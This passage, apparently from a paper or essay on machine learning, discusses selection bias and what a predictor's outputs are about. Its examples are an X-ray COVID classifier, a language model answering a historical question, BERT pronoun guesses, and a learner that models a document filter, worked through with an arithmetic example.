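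The objection is right that we can't find the error by examining the learner alone, since the same learner is accurate in one use and inaccurate in another. But if its outputs aren't about anything until someone uses them, the learner isn't right about the next collected example either. Measuring a classifier's test accuracy already treats its outputs as being about the test examples. We can equally treat them as being about the patients or documents that people later use it on.

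The way people deploy a predictor usually determines what its output is about. If a hospital displays the output of an X-ray classifier as the probability that a patient has COVID-19, the hospital is making a claim about that patient. If the number is high only because of the lettering on the X-ray, as could happen with the models that DeGrave and colleagues tested, the claim is unfounded. The engineers could fairly defend the training by saying that they only trained the classifier to match labels in data like theirs, but the claim about the patient would still be unfounded.

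The objection is even weaker for a language model that answers questions in sentences, because the ordinary meaning of the words determines what an answer is about. If someone asks the model whether boys far outnumbered girls among teenagers in 1801, "yes" is a false answer, however many more boys than girls appeared in its training text. BERT's guess at a missing pronoun is a less clear case, because "he" may be a good guess about the sort of text BERT was trained on, even though it is no better than "she" as a guess about a teenager in 1801.

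Both the learner's output and the user's decision can be at fault, and what we do next depends on which one we blame. If we think the use was wrong, we can leave the learner unchanged and use it only on documents that have passed the filter. If people need predictions about the whole web, we have to change the data or the learner.

### When a learner represents the selection rule

A learner that represents the population and the filter separately can be right about both the filtered documents and the web. It would still need causal knowledge to predict the effect of making a document's prose worse, because it can't infer from the correlation in the population whether writing quality affects links.

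Such a learner can also be mistaken in a way that requires no interpretation by a user. Suppose it represents the filter as keeping 20% of the documents with neither feature instead of 10%, the same mistake that spoiled the weighting earlier. It will then infer that there are only 3,200 such documents for every 1,600 that are linked but badly written, so that 33% of badly written documents on the web are linked. Its prediction for badly written documents that pass the filter is still exactly 60%, because the two errors cancel:

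(1,600 × 0.6) / (1,600 × 0.6 + 3,200 × 0.2) = 960/1,600 = 60%

This learner would have the lowest possible loss on the training data and on any test set collected in the same way. But one part of it represents the web incorrectly, whatever anyone uses the learner for. Someone could discover the error only by looking at documents the filter discarded or finding out how many it discarded.
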